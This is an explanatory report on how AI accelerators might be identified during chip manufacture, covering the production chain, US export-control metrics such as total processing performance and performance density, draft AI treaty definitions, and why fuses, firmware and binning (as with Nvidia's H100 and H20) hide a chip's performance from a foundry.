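# Physical markers that identify AI accelerators during chip manufacture

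## How an AI accelerator is made and who can see what

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to run the matrix arithmetic of AI models at high speed, usually in a data centre. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of these chips or more, and very few companies can make them. Governments have therefore come to treat accelerators as the part of AI development that outsiders can count and control. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and several research groups have drafted international agreements that would track each new accelerator from the factory to its data centre. Any such rule depends on being able to tell accelerators from other chips, and tracking them from the factory means doing so on the production line.

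Proposals for international AI agreements have mostly left open which types of chips inspectors should monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which six include tracking of chip production and three include inspections of fabrication plants. It notes that an agreement has to specify which chip types to track, but limits its own analysis to accelerators, excluding consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that inspectors will have to identify certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, much as US export controls do. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how methods from nuclear inspections might apply in a chip plant. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines to measure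 output, check purchases of materials, and monitor the exits for undeclared shipments. These methods could show how many chips a plant makes but not what kind, and Baker calls the choice of chip types to monitor an open question in a footnote.

The mix of products makes AI accelerators harder to identify during manufacture. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced processors, reports that in 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, using 305 technologies. The products went into phones, cars and household electronics as well as data centres.

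### From design files to a server

*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) explains how an AI accelerator is made, using Nvidia's H100 from 2022 as the example. Newer accelerators differ in many details but go through the same broad stages.

The work starts with a designer such as Nvidia, which owns no factories. Its engineers decide what the chip should do, design the circuits or license ready-made blocks from other firms, and use software to turn the result into a physical layout, which takes a year or longer. They have to design for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, because the foundry (the company that makes the wafers) supplies a design kit that works only for that process. Node names such as "5 nm" once gave the size of a transistor, but they no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. A smaller number now means a later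 generation with more transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3E process fits about 216 million in that area, by one estimate.

When the layout is ready, the designer sends the foundry files that describe the shapes on every layer of the chip. The designer usually doesn't tell the foundry how fast the finished product will run, which parts of its circuit will be active, or who will buy it.

Mask makers, who may work for the foundry or for an outside firm, turn the files into photomasks, the stencils through which light will print each layer. They distort the shapes on each mask to compensate for the way light spreads, so a mask does not look exactly like the pattern it prints. They can work out the chip's size from the masks and files and can see that some areas repeat, but they do not need to know what those areas compute.

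The foundry then prints the circuits on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 mm across. Machines lay down a material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, expose it through the mask and etch away whatever the pattern leaves bare. The process takes hundreds of steps. The foundry makes the transistors first, then the layers of metal wiring that connect them, and finally a protective layer with gaps for outside connections. Each finished wafer carries many copies of one rectangular circuit, called dies.

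At this point the foundry knows the die's area, its process node and which customer ordered it, but it is less certain that anyone there knows what the die is for. The most revealing circuit would be a matrix engine, which multiplies small grids of numbers as a single operation. Running a neural network consists largely of such multiplication. Multiplying two 4 by 4 grids in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications, since each of the 16 results is a sum of four products, and a conventional arithmetic unit would work through them a few at a time. An H100 has hundreds of matrix engines. A specialist with the layout files could probably find the repeated blocks and make a good guess at their purpose. A visitor who saw only a finished wafer would do worse, because the transistors lie underneath the wiring.

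TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2024 that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into the later use and users of products that contain its chips (Taipei Times, 2025). The company had reason to stress this limit, because it had emerged some months earlier that its AI silicon had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. The statement also concerns who ends up with a chip and what they do with it, and does not address whether TSMC's engineers could recognise an accelerator design.

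Companies then run a first test of the dies, often while they are still in the wafer. A machine touches the contacts with fine probes and runs electrical checks. The yield, the proportion of dies that work, varies widely. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields of 10–20% for Samsung's first 3 nm process and 60–80% for TSMC's, so an inspector who counted only wafers could estimate several times too many or too few working chips. The test operators see which dies pass and how much current the dies draw. The designer decides what to do with an imperfect die, and can have the damaged part permanently switched off and sell the rest as a lesser product.

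Other factories make the memory. An accelerator has to move data in and out of memory much faster than ordinary memory chips allow, so most leading designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies connected vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate HBM production, and NVIDIA buys memory from all three, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). A memory maker knows the capacity and speed of each stack and the name of its own customer, but it does not need to handle the processor.

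Packaging joins the processor and memory. An ordinary chip needs little more than a protective covering and a set of contacts, which many outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) can provide. An H100 needs more complex packaging, in which TSMC places the processor die beside six stacks of HBM (five in some versions) on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring fine enough to carry data between them at high speed. The interposer sits on a base that connects to the circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Workers on this line are the first who can see all at once how large the processor is, how many memory stacks surround it and how the interposer joins them.

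The foundry can also package the chips. On TSMC's earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 (reproduced in a SemiWiki post), chairman C.C. Wei defined the foundry industry as wafer manufacturing, packaging, testing and mask making. A company that does all four for one customer can connect what it learns at each stage, but if the customer divides the work among several firms, each sees only its own part.

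The finished package goes through final testing, including burn-in, in which testers run the chip at extreme temperatures and voltages. This is the first stage at which anyone can operate the processor together with its memory. Testers who have the designer's programme can watch the chip work, but an outsider without it would not know how to operate the chip through its many contacts. Passing the tests does not determine how fast the product will run for a customer, which matters because US export rules depend on total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed.

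Contract manufacturers handle the final stage. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products. The package is mounted on a circuit board, and a server builder typically installs four to eight of these units in one machine, along with a central processor, more memory, networking parts and cooling. Grunewald and Phenicie compare the chip to a postage stamp, the mounted accelerator to a long hardcover book, and the server to two pieces of carry-on luggage. People at this stage have a product name and a parts list, so they hardly need a marker to identify the accelerator.

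An accelerator therefore becomes easier to recognize as it moves through manufacture, but by the later stages there have been more chances to divert it. A die sent to the wrong packager never reaches the server builder who would have recognized it immediately. The Huawei case suggests this risk is real, since intermediaries stood between the foundry and the company that obtained the silicon.

### Markers and their errors

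A marker is a feature, observable during manufacture, that is evidence that a chip is an AI accelerator. Candidates include HBM on the package and an unusually large die. A marker gives a false positive when a chip that is not an accelerator has it, and a false negative when an accelerator lacks it.

The consequences of each error depend on the rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted one of the most detailed treaty texts, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the development of AI systems much more capable than people, which they regard as an extinction risk. Under Article VI, monitors would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility. Any plant where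 such tracking proved unworkable would have to stop making AI chips. Other advanced chips could move between member states without restriction.

Under such a text, a false positive would put a shipment of ordinary processors under guard, with no sensible place to send it. A false negative would let an accelerator travel as ordinary goods, and even a small number of missed accelerators would matter because the draft allows no unmonitored cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s.

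Export controls produce the same two errors. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC warned that US rules from January 2025 might require it to get a licence to ship products made at 16 nm or below to any country unless they met certain conditions, which could delay or block some shipments. Such products include phone processors as well as accelerators. Even a marker that wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary products would flag more than a hundred of TSMC's 12,682 products by mistake.

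False positives are also easier to discover than false negatives. A company whose phone chip is held up at the border will complain and can use the design documents to prove its case, but nobody will complain about an accelerator that inspectors missed. A designer who knows which markers the inspectors use can also try to build a chip without them. A low rate of false negatives among today's products is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that inspectors would catch chips designed to evade them.

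### "Easily differentiated" and no "bright line"

How well could markers work? Scher and colleagues give two answers in the notes to their draft, and the answers pull in different directions.

In the notes on production monitoring, they are optimistic. They acknowledge that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce other chips, such as those in smartphones, but say the chips themselves are "easily differentiated". An inspector, they argue, could identify current AI chips by features such as their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components. In the notes on definitions, however, they write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips".

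The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant if they were large enough to carry a relevant missile. Scher and colleagues discuss this precedent but concede that chip production is more complicated to monitor, because a chip's function and capabilities are hard to discern from the outside. They leave the precise definitions and monitoring methods to an annex still to be written.

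Both statements can be true, since most chips can be easy to sort even if there is no sharp boundary between the categories. They also concern different parts of the treaty. The remark about the missing bright line explains the rule for data centres, which avoids classifying chips. Under that rule, an owner must accept monitoring if a cluster's total computing power exceeds a limit and its chips could be set up to train or run AI models. A fabrication plant has no cluster to measure. Article VI applies to AI chips as they come off the line, so the plant has to distinguish them from other chips, which the data-centre rule was written to avoid.

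Scher and colleagues also call the optimistic claim a snapshot and expect designs to change. The smartphone chip is a lenient comparison, because consumer graphics cards are more like AI chips. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that the two are designed and manufactured in a similar way, with the same equipment and materials. NVIDIA states that its RTX PRO graphics processors, sold for professional design and content work, use the same Tensor Core technology (its name for matrix engines) as its data-centre products. An inspector who looked only for matrix engines would flag those cards too, and would need some other feature, such as the kind of memory beside the die, to distinguish them from data-centre chips.

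## How laws and draft agreements define a covered chip

US export law controls AI accelerators without using the term. It covers them under entry 3A090, for advanced computing chips, in its list of restricted goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, gives the full entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

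The entry covers any integrated circuit that has at least one digital processing unit and meets a performance threshold, whatever its maker calls it. A note lists examples, including graphics processors, neural processors, vision processors and reprogrammable logic. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the chip contains matrix engines or what type of memory sits beside it. A separate paragraph covers HBM sold on its own.

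### Total processing performance

The main test is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C), a step that matrix multiplication repeats many times. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheets usually count them separately too, so the speed they list generally already equals 2 × MacTOPS, and doubling it again would give twice the correct value.

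Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit (FP16) numbers. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The highest tier of control starts at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

Multiplying by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. Chips can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so under a limit on operations alone, the same chip would count as twice as powerful in the shorter format. With the bit length included, a chip reaches 4,800 at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and keeps the running sum in 32 bits counts as doing 8-bit operations.

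If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value applies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. A chip with two units of 2,500 each therefore has a TPP of 5,000 and exceeds the threshold, although neither unit would alone.

The Bureau counts only a chip's speed on dense matrices, where the chip skips no work, towards TPP. Neural networks often contain many zeros, and some chips can skip part of the work when the zeros fall in a suitable pattern. This lets their makers advertise "sparse" speeds up to double the dense speed. An exporter who used a doubled figure for the H100 would wrongly calculate a TPP of 31,648.

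These calculations don't require running the chip. The Bureau assumes that the peak rate is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature, so in practice a chip's legal classification often starts from a number its designer published.

### Performance density and the lower tiers

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. A designer could divide one powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could connect them. To prevent this, the Bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. Dividing a chip into smaller ones reduces the TPP of each but leaves the density about the same.

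The current tiers date from October 2023, when the Bureau replaced its earlier four-part test with two simpler paragraphs (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The earlier test had also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Paragraph a is the stricter tier and paragraph b is the lower one. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets either of that paragraph's conditions.

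| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first condition | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second condition | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first condition | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second condition | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

Four equal chips made by dividing up an H100 would still fall in the stricter tier. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, but the same performance density as the H100. The H100's processor is a single die, and a standard lithography machine can expose at most 858 square mm at once, so dividing its TPP of 15,824 by 858 gives a density of at least about 18.4, more than three times the 5.92 limit.

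Dividing an H100 into ten chips would, on paper, avoid the entry. Each chip would have a TPP of about 1,582, and the entry doesn't apply below 1,600 at any density. But the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips and would lose some of their combined speed moving data between them. The density test therefore makes division less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

The other way to stay out of both tiers is to spread the same performance over more silicon. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square mm, three and a half times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, to get below a density of 1.6. With a TPP just under 2,400 it would need about 750 square mm, which fits on one large die.

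The applicable area includes every logic die in the product made on a process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Foundries have used these transistors for most processes since the 16 and 14 nm generation. Memory dies and logic dies made on older, planar processes don't count, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die made on an older process to the package. Areas of a modern die that do no arithmetic do count, so a designer could still lower the density by making the die larger than it needs to be.

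### The data-centre clause

The lower thresholds would cover many graphics cards and other consumer products if they applied to every chip. A note to the entry prevents this by excluding any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an applicable area of 400 square mm, and so a density of 10, belongs in the stricter tier if its maker sells it for data centres. The entry doesn't cover a chip with identical silicon if its maker designed it for games and sells it only to gamers.

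A chip at 4,800 or above stays in the entry whatever its purpose, though its purpose can still make it easier to export. Two of the Bureau's licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without an individual licence if it meets certain conditions, are open to powerful chips that are not meant for data centres.

A design team decides what a chip is "designed" for before the foundry receives any files, but a sales department can change how it is "marketed" after it is finished. The entry gives no physical test for either term, so a foundry cannot tell whether a chip is covered by examining it. The Bureau therefore presumes that certain advanced chips are covered unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise, partly on the basis of transistor count and memory.

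### The 2026 thresholds

Entry 3A090 determines which chips need a licence. Other provisions, with their own thresholds, determine how officials treat the application. Until January 2026, the Bureau presumed that it would refuse applications to send such chips to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A TPP of 21,000 is about a third higher than an H100's. The rule lists the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as qualifying examples.

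Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can exchange data with all of its working memory. It includes both HBM inside the package and graphics memory outside it, so moving memory from one place to the other doesn't change the total. Exporters can leave out memory that the processor reaches over links to other devices only if they have already counted that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth", which the application must list separately. The application must also give the capacity of the memory in the package and the peak power draw, and explain any change in the specifications since the model was launched.

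The January rule requires an independent American laboratory to confirm, before each shipment leaves the United States, that the chips perform at or below the stated figures. The laboratory may test a representative sample, but it chooses the sample itself and may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale. These tests provide considerably better evidence than the manufacturer's published peak, which the control list entry relies on. They are possible because the chips are finished by then and a laboratory can switch them on.

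In an August 2025 proposal, a US House committee called four chip parameters "observable, auditable". The phrase is fair for any parameter that a laboratory can measure on a working product. It would be misleading for a production line, where the people handling the wafer may be unable to observe a parameter that can be audited later.

In November 2026 the Bureau changed the rules again. The opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and the list of main changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe changes concerning destinations, customers and the evidence that foundries must have. Neither mentions new values for the TPP and density tiers or the two January limits, although the rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain them. The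 February 2025 text had required a licence to send a chip in the stricter tier anywhere in the world. The new rule formally rescinds most of the framework behind that requirement, which the government had never enforced, and adds five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, to those for which exporters need a licence.

It also introduces a threshold for whole data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that supplies more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold depends on who gets the computing power, so it applies even if the customer uses the chips over a network from another continent.

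### Treaty drafts

The treaty text drafted by Scher and colleagues uses the American formula, including its exclusion of sparse figures, to define a unit called the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues chose operations per second as their main measure because they consider it more relevant to AI training than memory or any other chip property.

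The draft sets its limit on unmonitored clusters in H100-equivalents. A "covered chip cluster" is a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The draft also gives the computing limit as 253,184 TPP and as 15,824 trillion operations per second. The second number matches the TPP of a single H100 only because the limit multiplies an H100's operations per second by 16 chips, while TPP multiplies them by 16 bits. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be over the limit.

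The draft's limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to be high enough that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident and low enough to make a forbidden training run impractically slow. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cluster at the limit would need two years to reach that number at its full theoretical speed, and about four years at half speed, which is closer to what training runs achieve. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations need approval and monitoring, and the same cluster could pass that threshold in about two weeks at half speed. The hardware limit is therefore much better protection against the largest runs than against medium-sized ones.

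The draft defines AI chips as integrated circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and may also include hardware designed for something else that can be "effectively repurposed". It treats them as a subset of advanced chips, meaning those made on a 28 nm or more recent process. A foundry could easily apply that process threshold, but it includes a very large share of ordinary electronics, so it does little to narrow the search for AI chips.

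Other proposals set much higher limits on clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. Two proposals besides the draft by Scher and colleagues would require a licence for clusters above a set speed, which is 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second in one and 10<sup>18</sup> in the other. These speeds correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s, if the operations are on 16-bit numbers. Both proposals would prohibit clusters above a limit a hundred times higher than the one for licensing.

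Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not depend on the threshold or the type of accelerator. They exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which has the practical benefit of removing older and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security features and would be harder to monitor. They leave open whether such chips could be used to break an agreement, but later in the paper they expect that better hardware and training methods that need less communication between chips will allow a given amount of training to run on consumer graphics chips. If they are right, the exclusion will become harder to defend over time.

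The three approaches can classify the same product differently, such as a gaming card with a TPP of 4,000 and 24 gigabytes of memory. American export law does not cover the card because its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not meant for data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten would exclude it as a consumer product. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would count as about a quarter of an H100, and 54 such cards in one room would be a covered cluster because their combined memory would exceed the limit, though their computing capacity would not.

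### Physical features, measured performance and intent

The criteria in these definitions require different kinds of evidence. Some are physical features, such as die size. Others are performance figures, which come from running the chip or trusting someone's calculation of what it can do. The rest depend on what the designer or seller intended.

| Element | Where it applies | Kind |
|---|---|---|
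| TPP | US control list, January 2026 limit, treaty unit of Scher and colleagues | Measured performance |
| Applicable die area | US performance density | Physical feature |
| Non-planar transistors | Which dies count towards that area | Physical feature |
| Performance density | US tiers below a TPP of 4,800 | Performance divided by a physical feature |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | US exclusion | Intent |
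| Total DRAM bandwidth | January 2026 limit | Measured performance |
| 28 nm process or more recent | Advanced chips in the treaty draft | Physical feature |
| Designed primarily for AI | AI chips in the treaty draft | Intent |
| Can be repurposed for AI | AI chips in the treaty draft | Measured performance |
| Memory capacity | Clusters in the treaty draft | Physical feature |
| Consumer product or accelerator | Scope of Koopmanschap and Barten | Intent |

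A few of these are debatable. TPP is "measured" only loosely, because the American entry allows a theoretical peak. A chip's packaging and memory partly show whether it is a consumer product, but two cards with the same processor can be sold to different markets.

None of the physical features is enough to classify a chip as covered. Die area comes closest, because it enters the formula directly and a foundry knows it exactly. For example, if a package will contain a single modern logic die of 600 square mm and the chip is for data centres, it is uncontrolled below a TPP of 1,920, in the lower tier from there to 3,552, and in the stricter tier above that. If the chip is for some other use, it is uncontrolled up to 4,800. A worker who measures the die can calculate these boundaries, but also needs the chip's performance and intended market to classify it.

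## Why processing performance cannot be read from a wafer or package

To classify a 600 square mm die, a foundry worker would need its TPP, which is the product of several quantities. The design fixes some of them before the foundry prints a wafer. Testers and the chip's start-up software set the rest later, often after the die has left the foundry.

### The factors in the peak rate

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), a paper on how well data centres use their processors, breaks the peak rate of Nvidia's chips into three factors. They are the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the operations each SM can do in one clock cycle, and the highest clock speed. An SM is the compute block that Nvidia repeats across a die, and in the H100 each one contains four matrix engines. The H100's peak rate on 16-bit (FP16) numbers is:

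132 SMs × 4,096 operations × 1.83 billion cycles per second = 989.4 trillion operations per second

Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of about 15,830. The usual figure of 15,824 comes from rounding the speed down to 989. It also matters to an inspector how many SMs the die physically contains, which is more than the 132 in use, and which number formats it supports.

| Factor | H100 | What sets it |
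|---|---|---|
| SMs on the die | 144 | Design, through the masks |
| SMs in use | 132 | Testing, with permanent fuses |
| Operations per SM per cycle | 4,096 in FP16 | Design, though the maker can reduce it later |
| Clock speed for matrix work | Up to 1,830 MHz | Limits of the silicon, then testing and firmware |
| Number formats | 8-bit, 16-bit and longer | Design, though the maker can restrict a format later |

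A count of matrix engines is of little use without the rate of each engine. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) compared two Nvidia chips of the same generation and found that the engines in the RTX 3070 Ti, a gaming card, had a lower peak rate in every format than those in the A100, a data-centre chip. For the next generation, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) lists 512 engines for the RTX 4090 gaming card and 456 for the plug-in card of the H800, a version of the H100 for China, so a count alone would wrongly rank the gaming card higher.

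The silicon limits how fast the clock can run, but the maker sets the maximum for each product and can set different maximums for different parts of the chip. The H100's matrix engines run at up to 1,830 MHz in the shorter formats, while other work in the same SM can run at up to 1,980 MHz. Using the higher clock to calculate the H100's TPP would overstate it by 8%. For Nvidia's newer GB200, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* found no public document that gives a separate clock for the matrix engines, so it used the general one.

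A small change in clock speed can move a chip to another legal tier. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the A100 at 312 trillion FP16 operations per second on a die of 826 square mm. Its TPP is therefore 4,992 and its performance density 6.04, both slightly above the limits for the stricter tier. Lowering its maximum clock from 1,410 to 1,350 MHz would reduce the TPP to about 4,780 and the density to 5.8, which would move the chip to the lower tier without changing the silicon.

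A chip's TPP depends on the number format if its speed does not rise in proportion as the numbers get shorter. The H100 has the same TPP on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, the B300's TPP is 50% higher in the 4-bit format (3 × 4 = 12, compared with 1 × 8 = 8). A version without 4-bit arithmetic would have a third less TPP but would probably look the same from outside.

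### One die in several products

The H100's processor is a die that Nvidia calls GH100. It measures 814 square mm and has 144 SMs, according to an Nvidia white paper. The SXM version of the H100, which mounts on a special server board, uses 132 of them, and the version on a standard PCIe card uses 114.

Nvidia leaves some SMs unused because few dies of this size are free of defects. Testers sort the dies by how many blocks work and how fast they run, a process called binning. A top product leaves 12 SMs unused, so a die with up to 12 faulty SMs can still become one. Spheron, which rents out graphics processors, writes that dies unable to run 132 SMs reliably can ship as the PCIe version.

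Other products differ in clock speed or memory. The H100 NVL, another card version, also has 132 SMs but peaks at 835 trillion operations per second, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). If its SMs do as much work per cycle as those in the SXM version, its matrix clock is only about 1,545 MHz. The H200 has the same die as the H100 but more memory. Its SXM version has the same speed as the H100 SXM.

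The H20 is the most heavily reduced version. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its thresholds in October 2023. The company published its speed, 148 trillion FP16 operations per second, but not its number of SMs. The hardware news site Wccftech found the count, 78, in an entry in a public benchmark database and reported it in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

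| Product | SMs in use | FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GH100 at the H100's clock (hypothetical) | 144 | 1,079 | 17,270 | 21.2 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 |
| H100 NVL | 132 | 835 | 13,360 | 16.4 |
| H100 PCIe (preliminary speed) | 114 | 800 | 12,800 | 15.7 |
| H20 | 78 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The same wafer can therefore yield H100s with more than three times the TPP of the stricter threshold and H20s that fall outside both tiers. The H20 avoids the lower tier narrowly, and *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The chip's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which the tier begins for chips with less TPP. For a die of this size, the limit is 150 trillion FP16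 operations per second, and Nvidia set the H20 at 148 trillion.

Switching off SMs explains only part of the reduction. At the H100's clock speed and rate per SM, 78 SMs would do about 585 trillion operations per second, four times the published figure. The general clock cannot be four times slower, because the H20 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic about two thirds as fast as the H100 with 59% as many SMs. Nvidia must therefore have limited the matrix engines specifically. It could have met the same legal limit by leaving only 20 SMs on at full speed, but the chip would then also have lost most of its capacity for ordinary arithmetic.

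The H20's 66 idle SMs also help it legally, because they still count towards the die area and so lower its density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) tells exporters to count even the memory cells built into a logic die and, if logic dies are stacked, the area of every level. If Nvidia had designed a new 400 square mm die with the same TPP, its density would have been 5.92, high enough for the stricter tier.

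IFP estimates that the H20, despite its low TPP, is 20% faster than the H100 at running trained models, a task that often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The US government has since required a licence to sell the H20 to China, though its reason was the risk that buyers would build supercomputers with the chip.

### Permanent fuses and reversible limits

A maker can enforce a limit permanently in hardware or reversibly in software. Hardware limits can use fuses, tiny elements on the die that test equipment can change only once. When the chip starts, it reads its fuses and ignores the blocks they mark as disabled. A software update cannot repair a blown fuse. Firmware and microcode, the low-level code that controls the chip's operation, can impose similar limits, but anyone who can replace the code may be able to remove them.

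Nvidia has combined both methods. Its RTX 4090D is a slower version of the RTX 4090 for the Chinese market. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reports that both cards use the AD102 die, which has 144 SMs, but that the 4090 uses 128 of them and the 4090D uses 114. The 4090D's firmware and driver also limit its performance, and it has a different device number that prevents owners from installing the 4090's firmware, which suggests that fuses do not enforce every limit.

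Nvidia said that the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections to other chips, "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit, as AI Business reported in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. A claim like this is very important for an export control because the buyer will have years to look for a way around the limit. An outsider can test the claim only by trying to exceed the limit on a working chip.

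The American entry treats both kinds of limit the same way. It uses the highest rate that is theoretically possible, a phrase already found in the *Technical Note on "Adjusted Peak Performance" ("APP")*, which defined an earlier US measure of computer speed. A strict reading would include any speed a buyer could restore by replacing the firmware. In practice, though, the Bureau relies on the speed the maker advertises, which would be the speed with the limit in place.

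Neither kind of limit shows on a wafer or a closed package. An inspector who weighed, measured and X-rayed an H20 would find the same processor die as in an H100. The designer may not even decide which dies will become H20s until the wafer is finished and testers know how good each die is.

### Design files and die photographs

Removing the layers above the transistors and photographing the bare die reveals its repeated compute blocks. An engineer could count 144 of these blocks, called SMs, on a GH100 whether the finished product was an H100 or an H20. The design file shows the same count without damaging a chip, and its detail would help a specialist estimate how many operations each block can do per cycle.

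Neither source gives the product's clock speed. An engineer would have to assume one, and the result would be an upper bound on TPP. Maximum clocks on Nvidia's chips range from 1,410 MHz for the A100 to 2,520 MHz for the RTX 4090. Applying these two speeds to a full GH100 gives bounds of about 13,300 and 23,800. The January 2026 limit for case-by-case review is 21,000, which falls between them.

Foundries may not be allowed to look for these blocks. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the findings published with its January 2025 rule that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and that performance can be hard to judge even from the file. It also concluded that designers who want to divert chips may misstate the chips' performance in ways a foundry would struggle to check. It called this risk "not hypothetical" because it had seen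 persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

Packaging adds another uncertainty. The Bureau warned that if a foundry does not control packaging, a customer could have another company build the die into a product that exceeds the thresholds. Two dies configured like the H20's in one package would have a combined TPP of 4,736 and fall in the lower tier, while three would have 7,104 and fall in the stricter one. Nvidia already sells processors with two large dies in one package, such as the B200. The Bureau decided that rules for foundries would work better if they used quantities that manufacturers can verify, namely process node and transistor count.

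Treaty inspectors could have wider access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might evaluate chip designs and then check that a few randomly selected chips match them, to make sure that chips contain any required security features and no hidden way to bypass them. The same access would help inspectors estimate performance, since they could see the engines in full detail and question the engineers. They would still need to check the fuses and firmware, because an H20 and an H100 both match the GH100 design.

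### Regulating the upper bound

A regulator could avoid the problem of fuses and firmware by counting every compute block on the die at its full rate, regardless of what the maker had switched off. The H20 would then have a TPP of about 17,270 and fall in the stricter tier with the H100. A designer who wanted to sell a weaker version abroad would have to pay for a new design and a new set of masks. This result would be an advantage to those who, like IFP, think the H20 should be controlled anyway.

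The rule would also cover many gaming cards. Nvidia could no longer sell the RTX 4090 freely to China, so the card's TPP must be at least 4,800, the threshold for products not meant for data centres. The card uses 128 of the 144 SMs on its die, so the upper bound for the full die must be at least 5,400. The rule would therefore control every product made from the die, including the RTX 4090D and cards with far fewer working SMs.

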